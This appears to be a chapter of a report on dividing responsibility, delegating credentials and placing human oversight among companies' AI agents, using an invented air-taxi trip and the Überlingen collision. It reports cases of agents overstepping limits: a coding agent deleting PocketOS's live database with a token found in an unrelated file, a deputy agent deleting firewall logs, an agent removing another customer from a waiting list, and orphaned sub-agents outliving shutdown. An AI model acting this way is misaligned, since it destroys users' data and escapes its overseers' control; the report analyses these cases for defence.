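Oddly, adding a member to the loop makes accountability easier. With ten members the threshold rises to 0.9, but just below it each member can carry only slightly more than a tenth of the responsibility. Spreading responsibility this thinly is the problem of many hands, yet it satisfies the axioms.

AI agents can also hold shares of responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that an optimising system cannot bear responsibility, so using one concentrates responsibility on designers, deployers and operators. If only people can hold shares, the controller in the two-member loop can take at most $1 - \Lambda$. Under these axioms, then, one party cannot carry the whole responsibility for what such a loop produces once the coordinator has any compound autonomy, even far below the threshold. The threshold marks only the point at which the shares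 of all members, including software, stop adding up to 1.

The foreseeability bound has problems even without AI. Suppose an operator knows that one landing in a thousand at a site injures somebody. The probability it could foresee is 0.001, so its share of the responsibility for an injury cannot exceed 0.001, even though it understood the risk perfectly. Common outcomes create the opposite problem. If storms nearly always lead to a diversion, the controller can predict the diversion without understanding the coordinator. A formula in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the main proof omits it, so $1 - \Lambda$ is not a valid ceiling for outcomes that are likely anyway. The other half of the result, that suitable shares always exist below the threshold, also relies on the assumption that the members' foreseeability adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this assumption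 from a legal test of causation rather than deriving it from their model.

They checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. Only a programming error could have produced one, because they calculated the unallocated share with the theorem's own formula, which is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds the threshold. They acknowledge that the check tests only internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured these quantities in working systems. The autonomy figures in their hospital and trading examples are also invented.

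The claim that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility holds "at a fixed autonomy level", but in the model, a better view of the agent's beliefs counts as a reduction in its autonomy. A company that gives its controllers a clearer view of the coordinator may therefore move below the threshold.

Existing law avoids the contradiction because some of its doctrines do not satisfy all the axioms. Strict liability, as Kiener explains, depends on what a person did and not on what they knew or intended, so the foreseeability bound does not limit it. Vicarious liability violates attributability because it can make an employer pay for an employee's act even if nothing the employer did changed the outcome. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of several defendants, so two defendants each have a share of 1, for a total of 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga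 cite this doctrine in support of completeness, but it fits their axiom badly. An injured passenger could thus receive full compensation even when the system is well above the threshold.

### Who could have settled the decision

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a narrower result that is easier to use in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, the agent could have guaranteed the opposite. In their example, American Minuteman missiles launch only if the President gives the order and two officers then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order but an officer does not turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

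Naumov and Tao show that when everyone knows what the others have done, a procedure leaves no gaps in responsibility if and only if every possible course of events reaches a point where a single agent could settle the outcome either way. They call this an elected dictatorship. The agent need not be the same one each time. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) adds that a procedure that never makes several agents responsible for the same outcome must also be an elected dictatorship.

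Suppose the trip company's controller and the air-taxi control room must both approve any diversion. If the aircraft diverts to a closed vertiport, both are responsible, since either could have refused. If it flies on into the storm because one of them withheld approval, neither is responsible, since neither could have ordered the diversion alone. Requiring a second approval therefore helps prevent a wrong diversion but can leave nobody responsible for a missed one. Giving the control room the final decision closes this gap, but only if it knows which vertiports are open. Naumov and Tao compare an agent without such knowledge to someone drawing straws, whom nobody would blame for pulling the wrong one.

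### Weights along a delegation chain

Even with a clear final decision-maker, the companies may want to divide responsibility among everyone who contributed. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, does this according to how much authority each agent passed on. A delegation degree of 0 means that the next agent only makes a recommendation, and a degree of 1 means that it acts without review. For a chain of $k$ agents below the first principal, with degrees $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_k$, the accountability weight of agent $j$ is

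$$w_j = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_j \,(1 - \alpha_{j+1}), \qquad w_k = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_k$$

Each agent is responsible for the authority it received, minus the part it passed on. Suppose the trip company delegates to its coordinator with degree 0.9, the coordinator delegates to the air-taxi operator's dispatch program with degree 0.5, and the dispatch program delegates to the aircraft's landing software with degree 0.8.

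| Member of the chain | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Dispatch program | 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.09 |
| Landing software | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Total under Sun's definition | | 0.90 |
| Trip company, which Sun's definition omits | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |

Sun's lemma that the weights always add up to 1 is wrong. They add up to the first delegation degree, here 0.9, because all the other terms cancel, but the proof uses 1 instead. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the first principal, the trip company, kept for itself, so the lemma holds only if the first principal delegates all its authority. Adding a weight $w_0 = 1 - \alpha_1$ for the first principal fixes the lemma.

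The omission matters most when the first principal keeps most of the control. If the first degree were 0.2, the listed weights would add up to only 0.2, and the division would leave out the company that made most of the decision.

Sun also gives an upper limit on any one agent's weight, $1 - (1 - \bar{\alpha})^k$, where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the highest delegation degree in the chain. The limit is 0.999 in this example, so it rules out almost nothing. The paper presents no experiments so far, and it is unclear how anyone would measure a delegation degree of 0.5. Such a degree could make sense for an investment program that blends two portfolios equally, but not for an aircraft that has to land at a single vertiport. The weights also depend only on how the companies set up the chain, so they would be the same if the landing software had worked perfectly and the coordinator alone had caused the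 accident.

### Two failures, either of them sufficient

Other methods start from what went wrong. Suppose the aircraft accepts a landing site if either company's list shows it as open, and both lists wrongly show the closed vertiport as open. Correcting one list would not have prevented the landing, because the other would still have been wrong. Therefore, the everyday test of whether the harm would have happened without a given failure clears both companies.

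Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given failure. If that number is $k$, the degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Here $k$ is 1, because if the air-taxi operator's list had been right, the outcome would have depended on the trip company's error, and vice versa. Each company therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

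The Shapley value comes from economics, where it divides a joint profit among the people who produced it. Here, each failure's share is the average of what it adds when the failures are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. Whichever wrong list is introduced first causes the landing, and the other adds nothing. Each list comes first in half of the orders, so each company again gets 1/2.

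The methods differ if the aircraft accepts a site only when both lists show it as open:

| Rule in the aircraft | Degree of responsibility, each company | Total | Shapley share, each company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong list is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both lists must be wrong | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under the second rule, either company could have prevented the landing by keeping a correct list, so each has a degree of 1. The degree measures how decisive a failure was, and the degrees need not add up to 1. Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they are better suited to dividing a bill. According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), the Shapley value is the only division of group blame that distributes all of it, treats equal contributors equally and gives more to anyone who contributes more.

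The degree of responsibility can also hide differences between the parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, where players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible, as are players 2 and 3. A degree based on the smallest responsible group gives every player 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. Shapley shares for these groups would be 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

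But the degree can reflect details of timing that a simple Shapley calculation ignores. If the aircraft reads the trip company's list first and stops as soon as it finds the site listed as open, Chockler and Halpern's method no longer counts the air-taxi operator's error as a cause. The operator's degree falls from 1/2 to 0, although its list was just as wrong. A programmer may have chosen this order arbitrarily. The companies therefore have to agree on a model of what happened before anyone calculates shares.

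Neither number reflects what the companies knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations that party considered possible beforehand. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets and the marksmen don't know which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may prefer to consider what a party should have known. This would count against the trip company if it had received the closure notice and failed to update its list.

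### Naming one party or several

A party can answer for an outcome even if it has only a small share of the responsibility for it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review work from several disciplines and describe accountability as a relationship between a party that gives an account and a party entitled to demand one. The first party reports what it did, the second questions it, and a judgment follows. The remedy may be to correct the error, punish someone, pay compensation or prevent the failure from happening again. Different companies can provide these remedies.

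It therefore makes sense to name one party for each decision and to divide responsibility for the outcome among several. The named party should have the power to decide either way and enough information to decide sensibly. The passenger also needs one company, here the trip company, that must explain what happened on the trip as a whole, even if its share of the responsibility later turns out to be small.

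The shares are better calculated after an accident, but the contract can specify the method in advance. The drafter should include the first principal, decide whether the shares must add up to 1, and work through a case in which either of two failures would have been enough to cause the accident. A calculated share of 0.45 looks more exact than it is, because it depends on delegation degrees or a causal model that the companies may dispute.

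The empty last row should also name the trip company, along with a senior manager there who can change the rules and call the other companies together. Naming the controller on duty instead would only create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for outcomes they had little control over.

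## Granting and withdrawing an agent's authority across companies

When the air-taxi operator's dispatch program receives a message requesting a diversion, it must establish within seconds whether the message came from the trip company's coordinator and whether the trip company allows the coordinator to make such a request. Naming the trip company as the party that must explain the trip doesn't answer either question. Two people could settle both by phone, but programs need credentials, which are digital documents that the receiving company can check for itself.

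### Who the agent is and whom it acts for

An agent first needs an identity that stays the same from one task to the next. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent, not just its type or model. If the trip company runs forty copies of its coordinator and all log in as "coordinator", the air-taxi operator cannot block one faulty copy without blocking the other thirty-nine.

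Cryptographic keys make an agent's identity hard to forge. The agent signs its messages with a private key that it never discloses, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom rely heavily on this technique in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). They recommend that developers give every agent its own keys or certificates, and that companies keep a registry of approved agents and their roles and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. They also recommend that staff periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running.

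The guidance recommends that agents authenticate each other with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove who they are. Mutual TLS identifies the parties while the connection is open, but it leaves no signature on the message for a third party to check afterwards. A sender could therefore later deny having sent a message, although the agencies expect mutual TLS to prevent this (a property called non-repudiation). The companies need signed logs as well.

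Each agent's identifier also has to be linked to its principal, the agent's named owner. Without that link, a few people may be running a large number of agents without others realising it. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

The agent's authority comes from a credential that states what it may do, for whom, with which company and until when. Its identity alone does not authorise any action. The coordinator's credential might read, "may request a diversion of flight 12 to an open vertiport, on behalf of the trip company, until 16:00."

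Vaguely worded permissions are risky. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. A permission to "manage bookings" might cover both joining a list and removing somebody else from it, so a credential should specify which operations it allows and whose records they may affect.

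The six agencies' general advice is stricter than any of these measures. They advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Using a coordinator to choose landing sites for aircraft carrying passengers clearly goes against that advice, however good the coordinator's credentials are.

### Narrowing authority along the chain

When one agent passes a task to another, Reid and colleagues recommend that the second agent receive only the permissions its part of the task needs. If $S_i$ is the set of actions that agent $i$ may take and $t_i$ is the time its credential expires, every delegation should satisfy

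$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i, \qquad t_{i+1} \le t_i$$

It is easy to overlook the condition that no credential may outlast the one it was issued from. Suppose each credential in a chain of three agents lasts 15 minutes, and each agent issues the next one's credential just before its own expires. If a company withdrew the first agent's authority at the start, the third agent would still hold a valid credential nearly 45 minutes later. With the condition in place, every credential in the chain would expire within the first 15 minutes.

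The formula assumes a single source of authority, but the air-taxi trip has two. The trip company can allow its coordinator to change the passenger's journey and accept an extra charge. Only the air-taxi operator can allow anyone to move the aircraft. The coordinator's credential therefore lets it request a diversion, while the operator's dispatch program orders the diversion under the operator's authority. A diversion for convenience should go ahead only if both companies' rules permit it, but the operator's authority must be enough for an emergency landing.

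*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for checking agents' actions as they run, includes a similar rule, called authority intersection, intended to stop agents from gaining authority by handing tasks to one another. The six agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

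### What the protocols carry in late 2026

OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, already supports delegation. A server issues a token, a string of characters that gives its holder limited access to a service. Under the token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), an agent can present the token it received to get a new one for a particular recipient. The new token can identify the principal, the agent now acting for it, and any earlier agents in the chain.

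This covers much of the problem, but the new token is narrower only if the issuing server's policy makes it so. The standard also requires recipients to ignore the earlier agents when they decide on access and consider only the principal and the current agent. An investigator can use the full list of agents, but an untrustworthy agent in the middle of it will not by itself cause a recipient to refuse access.

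Agents' messages travel over two newer protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes both as maturing quickly and cites an MCP revision dated 28 July 2026. Both build on existing login methods such as OAuth. MCP's June 2025 revision requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass them on to other services, which prevents one kind of token misuse. In A2A, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. A caller still needs a separate credential to show whom it represents.

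Verifiable credentials work between companies that share no login service. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks the signature. The holder can use a decentralised identifier, which it creates from its own public key instead of getting it from a central registrar. The trip company could therefore sign a statement about its coordinator, and an air-taxi operator that had never dealt with the coordinator could check it.

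The verifier still needs a reason to trust the issuer. According to Reid and colleagues, the standards are mature, but no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists. They compare the situation to web encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free, a service nobody provides for agents. The gap matters most in open environments, because a trip company and two fleets that already have a contract can list whose signatures they will accept.

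The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* by South and colleagues in 2025. Drawing on it, Reid and colleagues say that a company can already use mature technology to link its own agents to accountable owners. But they say that between companies, each vendor's identity system may lock customers in, and no institution has clearly taken on connecting these systems.

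None of the mechanisms above reveals that a vendor has replaced the model behind an agent. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the model and measurements of its behaviour to the agent's identity. A trip company that reaches the LLM through the vendor's servers could not compute the fingerprint itself, so it would have to rely on the vendor to supply it.

Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person. Companies that already know each other could settle much of this sooner by contract.

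### A spending limit that changed during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues give an example of a valid permission that goes out of date. A company deploys a procurement agent in an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to \$20,000. The agent negotiates with the sales agents of several suppliers, and server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, the person in charge notices that the limit should have been \$10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

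The company withdrew the authority, but only in its own records. The seller may have had no way of knowing and may already have shipped the goods or reserved stock. A manager could cancel an order placed within one company, but the practical remedy here is the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period. More generally, they want authorisation checked again at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handoffs. The six agencies also warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision long after circumstances have changed.

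Ordinary software should make this check, because an LLM may skip an instruction to do so. In SARC, a gate outside the model tests each proposed action before it runs. Besanson ran the design on a simulated procurement task with 50 random seeds and found no violations of hard limits when the rules were exact. The design nearly guarantees that result. However, a gate that still used the old \$20,000 limit would have approved the purchase, so the gate has to read the current limit from the access management system each time it tests an action.

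Even an up-to-date spending limit may not be enough when an agent negotiates with several suppliers. Suppose an agent with a \$10,000 limit agrees to pay \$9,000 to each of two sellers at almost the same moment. Both deals pass the check, and the company owes \$18,000. To prevent this, the software should check a shared balance and reserve the money from it in a single step. The same applies when an agent divides its work. Giving three sub-agents a limit of \$10,000 each satisfies the rule that authority must not grow along the chain, but together they can spend \$30,000.

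### Confused deputies and shared credentials

An agent with valid credentials can also become a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. In one scenario from the six agencies, a company gives an agent broad access to install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

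LLM-based agents are especially prone to this error because developers generally do not train models to question a prompt sender's authority, as Reid and colleagues explain. Across companies, the deputy may be an agent that everyone trusts. If the passenger's assistant program gets the coordinator to have an aircraft held at the vertiport, the air-taxi operator sees only a properly signed request from its partner.

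The deputy's own log is therefore a poor place to look for the problem. The agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments while the audit logs appear legitimate. The problem becomes visible only when someone traces a request to its origin and finds that the requester could not have performed the action directly. To prevent this, the request should carry the requester's identity, and the deputy should check the requester's permissions as well as its own.

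Shared credentials make such tracing impossible. Several agents may use one service account, or an agent may use an employee's login. Signs of sharing are log entries that match more than one owner and a single identity active in two places at once. A company may also discover the problem when it disables an account and unrelated services stop working. Reid and colleagues recommend treating each agent as a separate user with its own permissions and never letting it use its principal's login.

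### Withdrawing authority from every sub-agent

Some agents launch sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If someone stops the parent agent and its sub-agents keep running, they become orphans that nobody supervises. Signs of an orphan include activity after its parent has stopped, such as logins or computing charges, and absence from the registry of approved agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that shuts down first signals its sub-agents to do the same. This works for an orderly shutdown, but an agent that crashes may never send the signal. They therefore also recommend time limits, after which a sub-agent stops by itself, and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

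A company can only request that a recursive shutdown continue into another company's systems. The trip company, for example, cannot terminate a program on the air-taxi operator's servers. It can revoke its coordinator's credential and every credential derived from it, but this takes effect only when the recipients learn of it.

Reid and colleagues describe revoking decentralised credentials as an unsolved problem, because nobody stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits a single trip better than an agent that runs for months. Ramil and colleagues explain that a shared registry, often a blockchain, can list revoked credentials. Each recipient still has to check it, however. Companies can test their arrangements by revoking a test agent's credential and timing how long each partner continues to accept it.

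Withdrawing an agent's authority must also leave the system in a safe state. The six agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. That is sensible for a purchase, but an aircraft that loses contact with a registry cannot stop in mid-air. The companies should therefore separate the two sources of authority here too. Revoking the coordinator's credential should stop the coordinator from sending new instructions, while the landing software keeps running under the air-taxi operator's authority until the aircraft is on the ground.

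### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, another company's coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

The two detailed accounts come from companies with reputations to defend. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when the data still seemed lost. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, written after Railway had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on the main events with each other and with the summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

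The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's programming interface (API) accepted it and deleted the volume, which contained the live database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

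The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane puts great weight on a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence, because an LLM asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The command and the token are much better evidence.

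Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the token in question covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane may still have a point, because these limits control where a token works more than what it can do. Even if restricted to the live environment, a token for changing the live service's domains might have been able to delete that environment's database. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the OAuth-based one for outside apps clearly offers finer permissions.

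All four companies could have done something to prevent the loss:

- **Railway** could have delayed the deletion. Its dashboard already allowed customers to undo one for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.
- **PocketOS** could have kept the token away from any machine where the agent worked. Crane says that the company would never have stored it there had it known what the token could do.
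- **Cursor** could have stopped the agent from reading unrelated files or sending destructive commands. Crane quotes its documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" for production environments. The rules in the agent's instructions were only text, which a model can fail to follow.
- **Anthropic** could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything. This would make such accidents rarer, but a model cannot reliably tell from a token and a volume number what depends on them.

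Railway was in the best position, because a delay works regardless of which agent sends the command or how it got the token. A delay can protect data but isn't an option for a landing, so the air-taxi operator has to rely on narrow credentials and a check before the aircraft commits to a site.

Railway also offers agents a separate route through MCP, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and users choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true only if the agent uses no other route. In April the agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by using an old token from a file, and it could do so again wherever a customer has left such a token.

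## Placing human oversight at each level

Credentials limit what an agent may do, but an agent can still make a bad decision within those limits. The trip company's coordinator, for example, may have valid permission to request a diversion and still choose the wrong vertiport. A person has to be able to catch that mistake, and who that person should be depends on the level of the holarchy at which the decision is made.

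### What a person can decide at each level

The table below applies this to the invented trip. The times are rough and would differ from one service to another.

| Level | What the overseer sees | Time available | Power to intervene | Decisions that belong here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine or task | One vehicle's position, battery and sensors | Seconds | Override or land one vehicle | Avoiding an obstacle; rejecting an unsafe landing site |
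| One operator's fleet | All of that company's vehicles and their condition | Minutes | Ground, reroute or recall its own vehicles | Which aircraft may fly in this weather |
| Coordinator | Each passenger's whole trip, and whatever the fleets report | Minutes, mostly between legs | Change or cancel the plan; ask a fleet to act | Whether to continue, rebook or end a trip |
| Federation | Combined traffic of all companies, with little detail | Minutes for a pause, weeks for a new rule | Pause part of the service; change the common rules | Capacity limits; who has priority over whom |

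At the machine level, a person rarely has time to help. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS at high altitude issues a warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach and an instruction at 35 seconds, and the pilots should reach the required rate of climb or descent within five seconds. Pilots in a cockpit can respond that quickly, but someone monitoring ten pilotless air taxis from a control room probably can't, so people contribute at this level mainly by deciding beforehand what the aircraft must refuse to do.

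The fleet's overseer knows things that the trip company doesn't, such as which aircraft has a weak battery. The coordinator's overseer knows that a diversion would leave the passenger at a vertiport with no scooters, but can only ask the air-taxi operator to change course. Neither can see the crowding when other companies divert to the same vertiport. If three companies each send three aircraft to a site with six free pads, only someone who sees all nine aircraft knows that three have nowhere to land.

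A sensible rule is to put each decision at the lowest level that has information on everything the decision affects and can still act in time. Sometimes no level meets both conditions. The aircraft can act in time but can't detect the crowding, while the federation's monitor can detect it but may be too slow. The companies then have to make the decision in advance, for example by reserving pads before take-off.

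### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

The three common ways to involve a person differ most clearly in what happens when that person does nothing. A system that needs approval before acting waits until the person approves, while a system supervised with a veto proceeds unless the person objects. When people set rules and review the results later, nobody is expected to respond during the event.

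Four criteria help in choosing between them: whether the action is reversible, how much is at stake, how unusual the situation is, and how much time there is. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and refer actions to a person if they are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. An emergency diversion meets most of the conditions for human review but leaves almost no time for it, so time should be the first criterion considered. If a person can't notice the request, understand it and respond before the options run out, asking for approval only makes them take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to make.

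| Decision | Reversible? | Stakes | Novelty | Time | Suitable form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter takes another street | Yes | Low | Low | Seconds | Rule with later review |
| Coordinator books a different second scooter | Yes, until the ride starts | Low | Low | Minutes | Veto by the passenger |
| Air taxi uses a new vertiport for the first time | Yes, before take-off | High | High | Days | Approval |
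| Air taxi diverts in a storm | No | High | Varies | A minute or two | List of sites approved before take-off, plus a control-room veto |
| Companies change the fallback rule | Yes, before the next flight | High | High | Weeks | Approval by both companies |

The storm diversion shows how to keep a person's judgement in a decision that must be made too quickly for human approval. A person approves the list of possible sites before take-off, and software chooses from it during the flight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that reacting to what agents do has structural limits, so overseers also need to act ahead of them. However, nobody can foresee everything. A vertiport may close after the list is approved, so the software must also check that each site is still open.

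A veto suits a booking, where the passenger has time to reject a change, but it protects nobody if the person who holds it is looking at something else. Measurement is also needed to establish how many decisions one person can follow.

### The three-step check and its fallback

The air-taxi design by Sadik and colleagues combines these approaches. For safety-critical decisions such as airspace clearance, the supervisor holon works through three steps:

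1. It checks the LLM's plan against aviation regulations.
2. It uses live sensor data, for example from collision-avoidance systems, to confirm that the plan is physically feasible.
3. It shows high-risk actions to human operators on a dashboard, and starts an automated fallback plan if their approval is late.

This order makes sense because software removes illegal or impossible plans first, so people only spend time on the rest. But the first two steps are less reliable than they seem, because Sadik and colleagues assign airspace compliance checks to the reasoning layer, which contains the LLM. If an LLM both drafts and checks the plan, it could misread a rule and fail to catch the error. Fixed software would be better for checking hard limits such as no-fly zones, with the LLM perhaps explaining the result to the operator.

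The invented accident would also have passed both checks. No regulation lists which vertiports are open at a given time, and sensors that detect nearby aircraft can't detect that a landing site several kilometres away has closed. The check also needs a third source, the closure notices. Sadik and colleagues mention such notices in an example where a scooter holon redirects a trip after a vertiport closes, but do not include them among the three steps.

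The third step also depends on someone defining "high-risk" out of sight, and that definition determines which actions people never see. Sadik and colleagues don't define the term. They describe replanning around a blocked route without manual intervention, which is reasonable for a scooter. But a storm over a landing site also blocks a route, so the distinction between the two cases can't depend on how the LLM words them.

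If the operator does not respond, the fallback takes effect, even though it differs from the plan on the dashboard and the operator may never have seen it. The step therefore only resembles approval before action, under which nothing would change without a response. An aircraft in flight cannot be held in that way, because continuing towards the storm is also an action.

Someone has to decide the fallback's time limit as well as its destination. Suppose an air taxi has 12 minutes of reserve when the storm blocks its approach, and it circles while waiting for an answer. Three vertiports are 4, 7 and 10 minutes away.

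| Time spent waiting | Reserve left | Vertiports within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | All three |
| 3 minutes | 9 minutes | The two nearest |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | The nearest only |

Whoever sets a six-minute limit has in effect chosen the nearest vertiport for every late approval, even if the fallback rule requires comparing sites. If that vertiport is closed, the aircraft has no safe option left. A one-minute limit keeps all three sites available but gives the operator very little time to think. Someone who understands both the aircraft and the control room should make this trade-off, because a software developer entering a default value may understand neither.

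The fallback's owner should therefore approve the time limit as well as the rule. Because conditions may change during the wait, the owner should also require the fallback to pass the same checks as any other plan when it starts, and should read the report each time the fallback runs. If three in ten requests for approval end in the fallback, it has become the normal procedure, and the company should judge its safety on that basis.

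### When two levels give opposite orders

Careful rules at each level can still lead to disaster if they conflict with the rules at another level. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for that airspace under an agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services. The controller was alone, moving between two workstations to guide a third aircraft, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning.

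*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs what followed. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued, although the copilot questioned this twice. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report their own descent 13 seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

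Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's orders the highest priority and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator followed American guidance, which told crews to obey TCAS. According to the FAA, the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control but also emphasised following TCAS over a controller's orders. Either priority might have worked that night if both crews had shared it and the controller had known about it. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate to send them in opposite directions, so a crew that ignores its instruction also makes the other crew's ineffective.

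A near miss over Japan 17 months earlier had shown the same problem. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew followed the controller rather than TCAS, while the other aircraft's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The 747 dived suddenly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people. Japanese investigators did not send their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

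The organisation's revised rules took effect in November 2003. The version in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload permits. The controller may not then try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report "clear of conflict". Once the aircraft deviates, the controller is not responsible for keeping it apart from others affected by the manoeuvre until the controller and crew have exchanged specific messages.

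The companies in the air-taxi trip could copy this structure. If the landing software refused an unsafe site, its refusal would override any instruction from the coordinator, and the aircraft would announce the refusal. The trip company would then send no new instructions until the air-taxi operator reported that the aircraft was safe. Both companies would log when responsibility changed hands.

Priority between levels should go to whichever has the freshest relevant information and the most thoroughly tested function, and for some decisions that will be a person. Überlingen does not show that machines should always outrank people. TCAS has priority over one narrow kind of manoeuvre, for well under a minute, and it uses data that a controller's screen may show late. An LLM that proposes a new plan has none of these advantages. Priority was also not the only cause of the accident, as the BFU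 blamed the controller's late reaction and a management that had tolerated single-person night shifts for years. Clear priority rules are the last protection when such failures occur, and they work only if every company trains for the same ones.

### Rules for drone traffic and driverless vehicles

Two sets of rules divide control between a vehicle and a distant overseer. One is the European Union's U-space regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/664, which covers drones in airspace that a member state has designated for them. A certified service provider must authorise each flight before take-off. It gives priority to emergency services and other special flights, and handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. The provider keeps checking its authorisations against new restrictions and can change or withdraw them during the flight. It also passes on information about nearby traffic,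 but the drone's operator must act to avoid a collision.

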